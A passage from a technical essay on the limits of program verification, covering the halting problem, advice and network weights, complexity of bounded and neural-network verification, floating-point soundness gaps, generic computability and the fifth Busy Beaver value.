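The second part guarantees only that some set A behaves this way, but the result carries over to halting. For any number i, we can write a program that lists the members of A and halts if i appears. This program is only a fixed number of bits longer than i, so a halting table for slightly longer programs contains the table for A. The halting table for programs of at most n bits has about 2^(n+1) entries. Roughly n bits are enough to describe it if there is no limit on the time taken to reconstruct it, but with a computable time limit the description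 must be at least a constant fraction of the table's length.

Daylight and colleagues also prove a related result that makes the gap easier to understand. Suppose we run every description shorter than n − 1 bits for a fixed time and collect the outputs. There are too few descriptions to produce every n-bit string, so some strings are missing. This procedure gives a short description of the first missing string, but carrying it out takes far longer than the time limit. Any description that produces that string within the limit is nearly as long as the string.

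If the trillion-parameter model stored the halting table directly, with one bit for each program, its 1.6 × 10^13 bits would cover all programs of up to 42 bits, which is five characters of ordinary text. More efficient storage can raise this figure by a constant that depends on the time limit. The lemma gives no value for the constant, so 42 bits is not the actual ceiling, but the lemma does determine how the ceiling grows. Doubling the number of weights raises it by one bit, and making the model a thousand times larger raises it by about ten bits, or little more than one character.

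The lemma concerns verifiers that settle every program up to a given length, including the vast majority that no one would ever write. A model of moderate size might still settle most of the programs its users care about.

### Weights as advice, and where the advice would come from

Complexity theorists use the term "advice" for an extra string that is fixed in advance for each input length and supplied with every input of that length. The time taken to produce the string is not counted. The halting table is advice, and so is H. We can also regard trained weights as advice if we imagine a separate model for each length of program.

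Advice can make an undecidable problem easy. Balcázar and colleagues give the example of a halting problem in unary notation, where a string of k ones stands for program number k. Each length has only one question, so one bit of advice per length is enough to answer it. Cabessa and Strozecki (2023), in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, survey networks whose weights keep changing as they run, a rough model of a verifier that goes on learning after release. Even when each weight is only ever 0 or 1, such a network can do more than a Turing machine if no algorithm could generate the sequence of changes, because the changes act as advice. If a learning algorithm computes the changes from data that another program generated, the whole system is an ordinary program.

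For the same reason, training cannot supply the advice. Suppose a training procedure, run on data that a program generates, produced for each n a model that is right about all programs of at most n bits. We could then decide the halting problem by measuring the length of any given program, training the model for that length and using its verdict.

The difficulty affects the labels, the correct answers that a model learns from, because no run can confirm that a program never stops. *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model trained on records of running programs, acknowledges this limitation. To test how well models predict termination, it uses labelled C programs from the software verification competition and the Termination Problems Database. The researchers translated the programs into Python, checked by hand that each label still held, and discarded the programs for which it did not. A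 set like this contains only programs whose termination or non-termination a person or tool has already determined.

The alternative is a time limit. A program that counts to 10^15 and then stops takes more than eleven days at a billion steps per second, so a one-hour limit labels it "runs forever". A model trained on such labels learns to predict whether a program stops within an hour, which is a decidable question. Sound tools give correct labels, but only for programs that the tools can settle. A model may still generalise from these to programs that no tool can handle, and it may often be right about them, but the training data contains nothing to correct it when it is wrong. (The number of examples a model needs is a separate question, discussed below.)

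Perhaps data from outside, such as everything mathematicians have written, contains information that no program could generate. Kurt Gödel similarly thought that mathematicians would keep finding new axioms evident, in a way no machine can imitate, and that this might settle every clearly posed yes-or-no question in mathematics. Levin argues against both ideas. He measures the information one sequence has about another by how much shorter a joint description is than two separate ones. By this measure, neither computation nor chance can add significant information about a specific sequence, such as one from which the halting table could be computed.

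Levin goes beyond this theorem with a postulate about the physical world. If k bits of instructions, such as an internet address, are enough to locate a sequence, and n bits are enough to define a second sequence mathematically, then the first has at most about k + n bits of information about the second. All published mathematics would then contain very little information about the table of true statements of arithmetic. Levin accepts that no one can prove the postulate, and compares it to the impossibility of drawing power from uniform heat. He supports it by arguing that we explain complicated processes by simpler ones, down to deterministic and random steps that cannot add the information. Even if the postulate holds, published work can contain proofs about particular programs, and a model can learn from those.

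### Weights with infinitely many digits

If weights could be arbitrary real numbers, a network could hold an infinite table. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, construct a recurrent network of about a thousand units that stores such a table in a single real-valued weight. The weight's base-9 digits encode one circuit for each input length, in order. Each circuit is a fixed arrangement of "and", "or" and "not" gates that gives the answer for every input of its length. When an input arrives, the network shifts through the digits until it reaches the right circuit, then simulates it. The encoding uses only the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which leaves gaps between the possible values, so the network never has to distinguish two numbers that are almost equal.

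Given exponential time, a network with infinitely precise weights can decide any yes-or-no question about strings, including halting, because a large enough circuit can contain any finite table of answers. Under polynomial time limits, its power equals that of a Turing machine with advice of polynomial length. Infinite precision alone does not let a network decide halting. A program can compute the digits of √2, so a network whose only irrational weight is √2 decides nothing that a program cannot. At least one weight must have digits that no program can compute, and Balcázar and colleagues show that a network's power grows with the amount of such information in its weights.

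A result in the same paper by Siegelmann and Sontag explains why this does not avoid the limits in practice. They prove that a network running for T steps uses only the first T bits of each weight, up to a constant factor. Rounding the weights to that many bits changes none of its verdicts within that time, so a network with rational weights, and hence an ordinary program, can reproduce those verdicts over any fixed period.

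Siegelmann and Sontag defend real-valued weights as a model of physical systems, where a resistance or a friction coefficient affects behaviour even if no one can measure it exactly. But physical systems are also noisy. Maass and Sontag prove in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions cannot recognize arbitrary regular languages* that a recurrent network with common kinds of noise in every unit cannot even recognise all the patterns that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can.

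A biased coin could also encode the halting table. The argument about randomised verifiers relied on fair tosses, but if the digits of the probability of heads encoded the table, a verifier could estimate them by tossing the coin repeatedly. According to Cabessa and Strozecki, real-valued probabilities do give networks more power than a Turing machine, though much less than real-valued weights do under the same time limits. Reading k binary digits of the bias takes roughly 4^k tosses. The coin's maker would also have to give it exactly the right bias, which no algorithm can compute.

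### Verdicts that may change

Everything so far assumes that the verifier's answer is final. In 1965 E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam separately studied procedures that may change their answer any finite number of times, as long as the last answer is right. Such a procedure exists for the halting problem. It first returns "runs forever", then runs the program, and switches to "stops" if the program stops. It changes its answer at most once, and its last answer is always correct.

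The user cannot tell when the verdict is final. If the procedure still outputs "runs forever" after a year, the program may stop the next day. No algorithm can detect in every case when the verdict has become final, because that would turn the procedure into a decider. The procedure is also unsound, because its provisional "runs forever" is sometimes false.

In one of his proofs, Kummer uses the general fact that if we know exactly how many times such a procedure will change its answer, we can wait for the last change and then trust the answer. For a single program, the number of changes is 0 or 1, and knowing which amounts to knowing whether the program stops. For all programs of at most n bits, the total is H.

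Some specifications remain out of reach even for a verifier that may change its mind. Suppose that M is a procedure that keeps revising its verdict on whether a program p stops on the pair (p, n) for every n, and consider this program:

```
program d, with inputs p and n
    run M on p, and watch its verdicts from the n-th one onwards
    stop as soon as one of them is "no"
```

Now let p be d. If M eventually settles on "yes", there is a last "no", and d runs forever for every n beyond that point, so "yes" is wrong. If M settles on "no", then d finds a "no" for every n and always stops, so "no" is wrong. M therefore settles on the wrong verdict or never stops changing it. So even a verifier that can revise its verdict any number of times cannot settle on the correct answer to "does this program stop on every input?" for every program.

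## Does the impossibility disappear when programs and running times are bounded?

A real computer has finite memory, its programs take inputs of limited length, and its users wait a limited time for a result. Given a program p, a specification and two limits n and t, the bounded question is whether p violates the specification within t steps on some input of at most n bits. This question is decidable because a verifier can run p for t steps on every such input and correctly report whether any run violates the specification. The impossibility does disappear in this strict sense, but the verifier may take far too long to be practical.

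### The cost of trying every input

Suppose p takes one 64-bit number and a computer tests a billion inputs a second. There are 2^64 possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10^19, so testing them all takes about 585 years. For a 32-bit number it would take about four seconds. A million computers could finish the 64-bit search in about five hours, but a function of two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs and would take the same machines about 10^16 years.

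The essay *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives a ten-line program that crashes only if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach conjectured in the eighteenth century that no such number exists, and nobody has proved it. According to the essay, we know that the program never crashes on 32-bit integers, but we don't know whether it can crash on 64-bit ones.

Limiting the running time helps even less. A programmer can make any program stop by adding a counter that ends each loop after 2^100 iterations. At a billion iterations a second, a loop would take 4 × 10^13 years to reach that limit, so no user would notice the change and the program would be no easier to verify.

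### Finding a violation and ruling one out

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that such algorithms can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every correct "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can check.

For specifications whose violations show up during a run, such as "never returns 700", the bounded question is whether some input makes program p violate the specification within t steps. Given such an input, we can confirm the violation by running p for t steps. This check takes polynomial time provided t is written in unary, as a row of t marks, so the question is then in NP.

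It is also at least as hard as every other question in NP. The standard hard question is whether a logical formula F is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes F true. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) turn satisfiability into a question about programs, essentially as follows.

```
program s, with input w      (one bit for each variable of F)
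    if w makes F true, return 700; otherwise return 0
```

Program s breaks "never returns 700" exactly when F is satisfiable. Every question in NP translates into satisfiability in polynomial time, and therefore into finding a bounded violation. Finding a bounded violation is also in NP, so it is NP-complete.

The all-clear is the opposite answer, so deciding whether it holds is coNP-complete. It means that no violating input exists, which no single run can show. The same asymmetry exists between showing that a program stops and showing that it runs forever, except that there the evidence only has to turn up eventually, while here it must be short. The all-clear often has short evidence, such as the remainder argument for the four-line program, but whether it always does is an open problem. For program s, the all-clear amounts to the claim that "not F" is true under every choice of values,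 and Cook and Reckhow proved that a proof system with short proofs of all such claims exists only if NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ.

### Limiting memory instead of time

We can also drop the time limit and restrict the program to m bits of memory, including its current position in the code. Such a program has at most 2^m states. If it runs for more than 2^m steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. A verifier can therefore decide whether the program terminates by running it and counting its steps with an m-bit counter. This may take 2^m steps, but it needs little more memory than the program itself.

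PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP and coNP, and verification of finite-state programs is PSPACE-complete. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* illustrates the difficulty with a program that has no loops or recursion, only true-or-false variables and function calls:

```
A()      = B(true) and B(false)
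B(a)     = C(a, true) or C(a, false)
C(a, b)  = D(a, b, true) and D(a, b, false)
```

The pattern continues until the last function evaluates a formula in six variables. Between function calls, "and" means "for every value" and "or" means "for some value", so A returns true if for every a there is a b such that for every c there is a d, and so on, that makes the formula true. In the essay's example, the formula is ((a and b) or c) and not d and (e or f). The program returns false because the formula is false whenever a and c are both false. One assignment is not enough to show that such a program returns true. The evidence would have to give a suitable b for each a and a suitable d for each combination of a, b and c, like a winning strategy in a game, and its size can double with every "for every".

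Dividing a program into modules does not generally avoid this computation. The essay reports a 2005 result by Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen that the exponential part of the work probably cannot depend on the number of modules alone, even when each module is a small finite-state machine.

### Writing the time limit in binary

A limit of 10^15 steps takes only 50 digits to write in binary, so a verifier that runs the program up to the limit takes time exponential in the length of the question. This exponential time is provably unavoidable. The proof adds a time limit to the program q that defeated every termination verifier. Suppose V answers every question of the form "does p stop on input x within t steps?" correctly and in polynomial time.

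```
program g, with input p      (k is the length of p in bits)
    run V on "does p stop on input p within 2^k steps?"
    if V returns "yes":  loop forever
    if V returns "no":   stop
```

The question that g passes to V is only about 3k bits long, because 2^k has k + 1 binary digits. By adding comments to g, we can make k large enough that V returns an answer in far fewer than 2^k steps. When g runs on its own text, it loops forever if V returns "yes" and stops well within the limit if V returns "no". V is wrong either way, so no such V exists.

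This is a case of the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 without relying on any unproved assumption. They showed that algorithms given enough extra time can answer questions that they could not answer before. According to Bournez and colleagues, the question is EXPTIME-complete for a single given input, which makes it as hard as any question that an algorithm can answer in exponential time. If the verifier must also find the input, the question is NEXP-complete, where NEXP is like NP but allows exponentially long evidence.

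The same construction works with shorter limits. A verifier that always answers within an hour cannot be right about every program that runs for slightly more than an hour.

### What this means for a trained model

Suppose a single trained model runs in polynomial time and correctly answers every bounded question with t written in unary. To decide whether a formula is satisfiable, we could write program s for it and ask the model whether s can return 700. P would then equal NP. Few complexity theorists expect that, but nobody has proved that the classes differ, so this argument rules out such a model only if P ≠ NP. When t is written in binary, we can use the clocked program g to prove that no such model exists without assuming P ≠ NP.

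A developer might instead train a separate model for each length of question and let the models grow polynomially with the length. The weights then act as advice that no algorithm has to be able to produce, so even P ≠ NP would not rule this out. But Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if polynomial-size models could settle NP-complete questions at every length, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. This hierarchy extends NP to questions that alternate "there is" and "for every" a fixed number of times, such as "for every configuration x, is there an input y that crashes the program?" The collapse would mean that two alternating blocks are enough to express all of these questions, whereas most complexity theorists believe that each further alternation allows harder ones.

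A model that is always right about whether a violation exists can also find one. We ask it whether some violating input begins with 0. If not, one begins with 1, and we repeat this for each later bit until we have the whole input. So if the right weights exist, "for every configuration x, is there a crashing input?" is equivalent to "are there weights such that, for every configuration x, the search with those weights finds a crashing input?" We don't need to check that the weights are right in general, because running the program on the input the search finds shows whether it crashes. The new question puts "there is" before "for every". Swapping the order this way lets neighbouring blocks of the same kind merge, until only one "there is" block and one "for every" block remain.

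Random choices do not change this conclusion much. Leonard Adleman proved in 1978 that if a polynomial-time randomised algorithm is right at least two thirds of the time on every question, then for each question length there is one fixed set of coin tosses with which a majority vote over repeated runs is right on all questions of that length. These tosses are again advice, so a randomised model of this kind would also collapse the hierarchy.

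| Question | Class | One polynomial-time model, always right | A polynomial-size model for each length, always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a violation within t steps, with t at full length? | NP-complete | impossible if P ≠ NP | impossible unless the hierarchy collapses |
| Is there no violation within t steps, with t at full length? | coNP-complete | impossible if P ≠ NP | impossible unless the hierarchy collapses |
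| Does a program with m bits of memory ever break its specification? | PSPACE-complete | impossible if P ≠ PSPACE | impossible unless the hierarchy collapses |
| Does one given input cause a violation within t steps, with t in binary? | EXPTIME-complete | impossible, proved | impossible unless the hierarchy collapses |
| Does any input cause a violation within t steps, with t in binary? | NEXP-complete | impossible, proved | impossible unless the hierarchy collapses |
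| Does any input ever cause a violation? | undecidable | impossible, proved | impossible, proved |

The last entry in the right-hand column follows from Barzdin's lemma. The lemma sets a minimum length for any description of the halting table that can be decoded within a time limit, and a polynomial-size model would be far shorter than that minimum.

A fast verifier can still be sound if it abstains on some bounded questions. Because these results concern growth and the worst case, they do not establish a length at which a particular model must fail, or how often hard instances arise, which the next section discusses.

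### When the program is a neural network

The program being verified may itself be a trained network. A network without feedback has no loops, so verifying it is a bounded problem. Most research concerns ReLU networks, where each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A typical specification is robustness, which requires that changing an image by less than a given amount never changes the network's classification.

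The inputs are real numbers, so there are infinitely many. But on any input, each unit is either on, meaning it passes its sum along, or off. Once we fix which units are on, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming can check in polynomial time whether any input that produces this pattern violates the specification. The on/off pattern is therefore short evidence of a violation, so the problem is in NP. A network with k units has up to 2^k patterns.

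*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) also sketches the hardness proof, in which units compute the logical operations in a formula. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not x" is 1 − x. For "x or y or z", let r(v) be v if v is positive and 0 otherwise, and let s be the sum of the three values. Then r(s) − r(s − 1) is 0 when all three are false and 1 when any is true. Other units detect any input that isn't exactly 0 or 1. A network built from these parts has a violating input exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

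In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Katz and colleagues stated that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) reports flaws in the published proofs and repairs them, so the result stands. The problem is hard even for very small networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves hardness for networks with one layer, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends it to a single hidden layer with a single output.

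A network that controls a machine runs repeatedly, with each output affecting the next input. Bournez and colleagues prove that for recurrent ReLU networks with only four units per layer, deciding whether the system reaches a given region is NP-complete if the number of rounds is written in unary, NEXP-complete if it is written in binary, and undecidable if it is unlimited. Their networks store the tape of a Turing machine in the base-4 digits of two numbers, using only the digits 1 and 3. Nearly every point in a solid region of inputs contains other digits and so encodes no tape, so the networks use another number as an alarm. For example, the input 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4, and the 0 after the point raises the alarm from 0 to 1/2 in the first round. The alarm never falls again, and the target region requires it to be 0, so invalid inputs cannot produce a false "yes".

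According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), complete verifiers for neural networks split the problem into cases, which takes exponential time in the worst case, while incomplete ones replace the network with a polynomial-time approximation and cannot settle every question. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder still to verify. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that deciding whether two transformers of a simplified kind always agree is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem that can be solved with exponential memory. It also describes transformers as largely beyond current verification tools.

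### The network that runs is not the network in the proof

The proofs about ReLU networks use exact arithmetic. Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the rest. With 32 bits, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 gives 0, whereas (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 gives 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both give 1. The output of a network unit that adds these three numbers can therefore depend on the precision and the order of the additions, which can change how later layers behave.

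Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit this kind of effect. They distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier correctly bounds the output of the ideal network, from practical soundness, where it bounds the output of the deployed network, whose order of operations may vary at random. They prove that interval analysis and its variants, the standard methods for theoretical soundness, do not provide practical soundness. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to their adversarial networks, which detect features of the deployment environment, such as the order and precision of operations, and change their behaviour accordingly.

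The sum of three numbers also shows how an interval can be correct for the ideal network but not for the deployed one. Interval analysis replaces each value with a range and rounds the ends of the range outwards. A verifier that subtracts before adding 1 never has to round and returns the interval from 1 to 1. This is correct for exact arithmetic, but a deployed network that adds the 1 first outputs 0. If the verifier uses the deployed network's order, it returns the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both results. When the order is unknown, the verifier has to allow for every possible order, and there are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is considerably harder to compute than theoretical soundness.

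Alsmann and colleagues found that, for specifications made of linear constraints, verification stays NP-complete when the network uses rounded arithmetic. This is consistent with the result because they assume that the verifier knows exactly how each operation rounds, so one run on a violating input is enough to confirm the violation. If the hardware may change the order of operations between runs, one run is no longer enough.

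Formally verifying a verifier's calculations doesn't guarantee that its results hold for the network as it actually runs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) demonstrates this with a formally verified tool. The tool computes a bound on how fast the gap between the network's top score and any other score can shrink as the input changes. If the gap is 2, the bound is 5 and the permitted change is 0.3, the gap can shrink by at most 1.5, so the tool certifies the input. It does these calculations in exact arithmetic, but the network runs in 32-bit floating point.

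Murray first searched three normally trained image classifiers for false certificates and found them only for changes between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6, which are far too small to matter. At the usual limits on the size of a change, his search found none. He then altered the classifier for handwritten digits by adding a million to every unit in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. The two changes nearly cancel in exact arithmetic, but in floating point they leave large rounding errors. The altered network's accuracy was 98.33 per cent, against 98.40 for the original, and the tool still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the limit that the network classified differently. In an altered classifier for colour photographs, 7.9 per cent of the certificates were false. These are minimum figures, since the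 search can miss counterexamples.

Rounding errors are therefore a small risk for ordinary networks and a serious one when an untrusted party supplies the weights. Murray bounds the rounding error over all permitted changes and requires a correspondingly larger gap. His certifier rejected every false certificate he had found and took milliseconds per input. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on the colour photographs, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss.

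Another option is to verify the code that runs the network, including its floating-point arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, assembled 912 C programs whose correct verdicts they had established in advance, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. One example uses SoftSign, which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for the input 15 and a slightly smaller value for an input about 0.000003 higher. All 912 questions are decidable, but the eight verifiers that Manino and colleagues tested gave the right verdict on 11 per cent of them on average and a wrong one on 3 per cent, so roughly one in five of their verdicts was wrong.

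## How rare can the unsettled programs be made?

Every sound verifier leaves some program unsettled, but its users might not mind if it missed only one program in a trillion. The theorems so far don't rule this out, because they show only that unsettled programs exist. To measure how rare these programs can be, mathematicians take all programs up to a given size, work out the share on which an algorithm fails, and ask whether that share falls to zero as the size grows. The answer depends on the programming language and on what counts as failing.

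### Silent answers and wrong answers

In *Generic computability, Turing degrees, and asymptotic density*, Jockusch and Schupp (2010) distinguish algorithms that sometimes give no answer from those that sometimes give a wrong one. They call a yes-or-no question generically computable if some algorithm never answers it wrongly and gives no answer on a share of inputs that falls to zero as input size grows. In verification, such an algorithm is a sound verifier that settles nearly all programs. They call a question coarsely computable if some algorithm always answers it and the share of wrong answers falls to zero. This corresponds to an unsound verifier whose accuracy approaches 100 per cent.

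A question can have a coarse algorithm but no generic one, or a generic algorithm but no coarse one. For an example of the first, we number the algorithms that list whole numbers, run each algorithm number e until it lists a number greater than e², and put that number in a set A. Fewer than e members of A lie below e², so A is very sparse, and an algorithm that always answers "not in A" is almost always right. A sound algorithm's "no" answers form a list of numbers outside A. If that list were infinite, it would contain arbitrarily large numbers, and the construction would have put one of them in A. So a sound algorithm can answer "no" only finitely often and "yes" only for members of A, which leaves nearly every number without an answer.

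The opposite example uses slices of the whole numbers. Slice 0 contains the odd numbers, slice 1 the numbers divisible by 2 but not by 4, slice 2 those divisible by 4 but not by 8, and so on. Jockusch and Schupp build a "yes" list and a "no" list, and use slice k to make algorithm k fail. They wait until algorithm k has answered on a long stretch of its slice, at least half of which is not yet on either list, and then put each unlisted number in the stretch on the list that makes the algorithm wrong. While they wait, they add numbers beyond the stretch to the "yes" list, so that nearly every number ends up on one of the lists. Then they repeat this with a longer stretch. An algorithm that always answers is therefore wrong about at least half of infinitely many stretches. But an algorithm that checks the two lists as they grow until its input appears is never wrong and settles nearly every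 number.

The watching algorithm runs forever on the numbers that never appear. If it could be changed to always stop, returning "unknown" when it gave up, replacing each "unknown" with a guess would produce a coarse algorithm. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a question almost decidable if it is decidable on some decidable set containing nearly all inputs, which is what a sound verifier that always stops needs. Jockusch and Schupp prove that this requirement is stronger than generic computability. For some questions, a sound algorithm that may run forever can settle nearly all inputs, but no sound algorithm that always stops can.

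### Machines that fall off their tape

For one common type of Turing machine, a sound verifier can settle nearly all programs quickly. Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved this in 2006 in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*. Their machines have a tape with a left end and no right end. The head starts on the leftmost cell, and if it moves left from there, it falls off the tape and the computation ends without counting as a halt. A program with n states is a table that gives, for each state and each symbol (0 or 1), the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

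If we fill in the table at random, half of all machines move left on their first step and fall off the tape at once. About another eighth go right once and then left twice. As long as a machine keeps entering new states, each move is like a coin toss, because the machine hasn't used that state's instructions before. The head then follows a random walk, and George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walk eventually returns to its starting point with probability one. A machine with n states typically takes about √n steps to repeat a state, so larger machines have more steps in which to fall off.

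The verifier therefore runs the machine for at most n steps. If the machine halts or falls off before repeating a state, the verifier gives the corresponding answer, and otherwise it abstains. The share of machines it settles slowly approaches 100 per cent as n grows. A rough calculation from the random walk gives an unsettled share of about 0.8 divided by the fourth root of n, which is 8 per cent for machines with 10,000 states and 1 per cent for machines with around 45 million.

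The verifier succeeds because most random machines fall off the tape early. The same test also handles nearly all cases of a harder question, whether a machine halts on only finitely many inputs, because such a machine reads only a few cells of its input before falling off.

Many textbooks use tapes that are infinite in both directions, so the head can't fall off. For any type of Turing machine, Hamkins and Miasnikov can settle the roughly 13.5 per cent of programs whose tables never mention the halting state. A random table omits that state with probability (n/(n+1))^(2n), which tends to 1/e². Hamkins and Miasnikov asked whether some algorithm can settle a majority of programs on two-way tapes. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) also left open whether their result extends to such tapes, and Bienvenu and colleagues still described that question as open in 2016.

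Even on one-way tapes, the unsettled share of machines with n states falls no faster than some fixed power of n. Take a machine p with k states and add n − k states that p never enters, with arbitrary instructions. The resulting machines all behave exactly like p and make up a share of 1/(4(n+1))^(2k) of all machines with n states. If a sound algorithm answered on at least one such copy of every machine, we could decide halting by running the algorithm on all copies of a given machine in parallel. So for some p the algorithm gives no answer on any copy, and the unsettled share is at least the share of those copies. Miasnikov and Alexander Rybalov call a question strongly undecidable if no sound algorithm can make its unsettled share fall exponentially fast, and halting is one of their examples. They also constructed a question about equations between strings for which, as Jockusch and Schupp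 report, no generic algorithm exists.

### Languages in which the share never reaches zero

Adding a state to a Turing machine multiplies the number of possible tables by a growing factor, so the copies of p become rarer as n grows. In many programming languages, the copies do not become rarer as programs get longer. Suppose a language ignores everything after an end marker. If p has k bits, including the marker, then files that begin with p make up a share of 2^−k of all longer files of any given length. As before, any sound verifier leaves all the copies of some p unsettled, so its unsettled share never falls below about 2^−k, where k is the length of that p.

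Bienvenu and colleagues, building on work by Nancy Lynch from 1974, prove a similar result for verifiers that may also be wrong. In every optimal language, the share of wrong or missing verdicts stays above some positive constant, which is the bound given earlier for randomised verifiers. A language is optimal if the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. The counting argument is the same. A lower failure rate would give too short a description of the number of halting programs. That description has to include the verifier's text, so the constant can shrink as the text grows.

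This dependence on length makes the bound very weak for large verifiers. It allows an algorithm with a text of v bits to fail on a share of programs as small as roughly 2^−v, and v is 1.6 × 10^13 for the trillion-parameter model discussed earlier. Bienvenu and colleagues also prove that a single positive constant works for every algorithm if the bound only has to hold at infinitely many program lengths. They choose lengths n whose binary digits begin with the algorithm's own text, so the algorithm can be read from n. Those lengths are at least 2^v bits, and with v this large, no one could store a program that long.

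For sound verifiers there is a stronger result, and its proof relies on a family of programs that we can write down. For each string x, consider this program:

```
program search_x
    run every program shorter than half the length of x, in parallel
    stop if one of them prints x
```

There are too few short programs to print most strings, so nearly all of these searches run forever. A sound verifier can confirm that search_x runs forever for only finitely many x. Otherwise, for any N, a program could use the verifier to find and print a string x of more than 2N bits for which search_x runs forever. That program would be only about log N bits long, plus a constant, which is less than N for large N. But x has no description of N bits or fewer.

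In languages that Bienvenu and colleagues call effectively optimal, search_x need be only a fixed number of bits, c, longer than x. These programs then make up about 2^−c of all programs, and a sound verifier leaves almost all of them unsettled. Unlike the earlier bound, this one depends on the language but not on the verifier, so a larger verifier doesn't lower it. The bound may still be tiny, about 10^−301 if c is 1,000, although the true share of unsettled programs could be much higher.

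The result doesn't hold for every optimal language. Bienvenu and colleagues construct an artificial one in which the halting programs of each length come first in alphabetical order. Given that between 40 and 41 per cent of the programs of some length halt, a verifier can accept the first 40 per cent, reject the last 59 per cent and abstain on the remaining 1 per cent. They show that a sound verifier for this language can abstain on an arbitrarily small share of programs at infinitely many lengths, though not at all of them. The length matters because the share of halting programs in an optimal language keeps rising and falling as programs get longer and never converges, so there is no overall percentage of programs that halt.

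### Bounded questions on average

When programs and running times are bounded, the obstacle is time, and hard cases may again be rare. Jockusch and Schupp cite the simplex algorithm for linear programming. Klee and Minty constructed inputs on which it takes exponential time, but it runs hundreds of times a day on real problems and always finishes quickly. To study such behaviour, Yuri Gurevich and Leonid Levin independently introduced average-case complexity, which averages the running time over a probability distribution on the inputs. Some NP-complete problems are easy on average, although this depends heavily on the distribution.

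In their 2006 survey of average-case complexity, Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan distinguish errorless algorithms, which are never wrong but may return "unknown" on a small share of inputs, from algorithms that may return wrong answers on a small share of inputs.

Random formulas show how much harder it can be for a verifier to make no errors than to be almost always right. The program s from the previous section returns 700 exactly when its input makes a formula F true. Suppose F has 200 variables and 1,200 conditions, each of the form "x or y or z" with three randomly chosen variables, any of which may be negated. A given input satisfies one condition with probability 7/8, so the expected number of inputs that satisfy all 1,200 is 2^200 × (7/8)^1200, which is less than one in a billion. A verifier that accepts every such program as never returning 700, without examining it, is therefore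 almost always right. An errorless verifier must establish that no input makes the particular formula true. Uriel Feige conjectured in 2002 that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for most random formulas when the number of conditions is a fixed multiple of the number of variables, however large that multiple is.

An errorless algorithm that always stops becomes an error-prone one if it guesses whenever it would have returned "unknown". Nobody knows whether every problem in NP has an efficient conversion in the other direction. The difficulty is in confirming that a program has no violation, since no single run can show this. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara and Rahul Santhanam linked the question to instance checkers, which test a solver's answer on one input by asking it about others. They showed that, for one natural type of conversion, finding an efficient conversion for NP is equivalent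 to finding a corresponding type of instance checker.

### Every machine with five states

One project settled every program of a given size, namely the Turing machines with five states and two symbols. The Busy Beaver value S(n), which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting if it starts on a tape full of zeros. The values for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof of this, which the bbchallenge.org collaboration completed in 2024. These machines use two-way tapes, for which no general result like Hamkins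 and Miasnikov's was known.

There are about 16.7 trillion tables for five states. The proof reduces them to 181,385,789 machines by starting with an empty table, running the machine until it reaches a missing instruction, and then trying every way of filling that gap. If the first instruction is "write 0, move right and stay in the same state", the machine runs forever without using any other instruction, so one argument covers all 21^9, or about 794 billion, tables with that first instruction. The procedure also keeps only one of any set of machines that differ only in the names of their states.

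The collaboration then applied a series of programs that return "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown". It calls them deciders, but in this report they are sound verifiers because they may return "unknown". The table simplifies the order in which the proof applies them.

| Method | Machines that run forever | Machines that halt |
|---|---|---|
| Run the machine and look for a loop | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
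| Collect every possible view of the tape near the head | 6,005,142 | 0 |
| Replace repeated blocks on the tape by "this many or more" | 6,577 | 0 |
| Check a finite automaton | 23 | 0 |
| Check an automaton that also keeps a running total | 17 | 0 |
| Run the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
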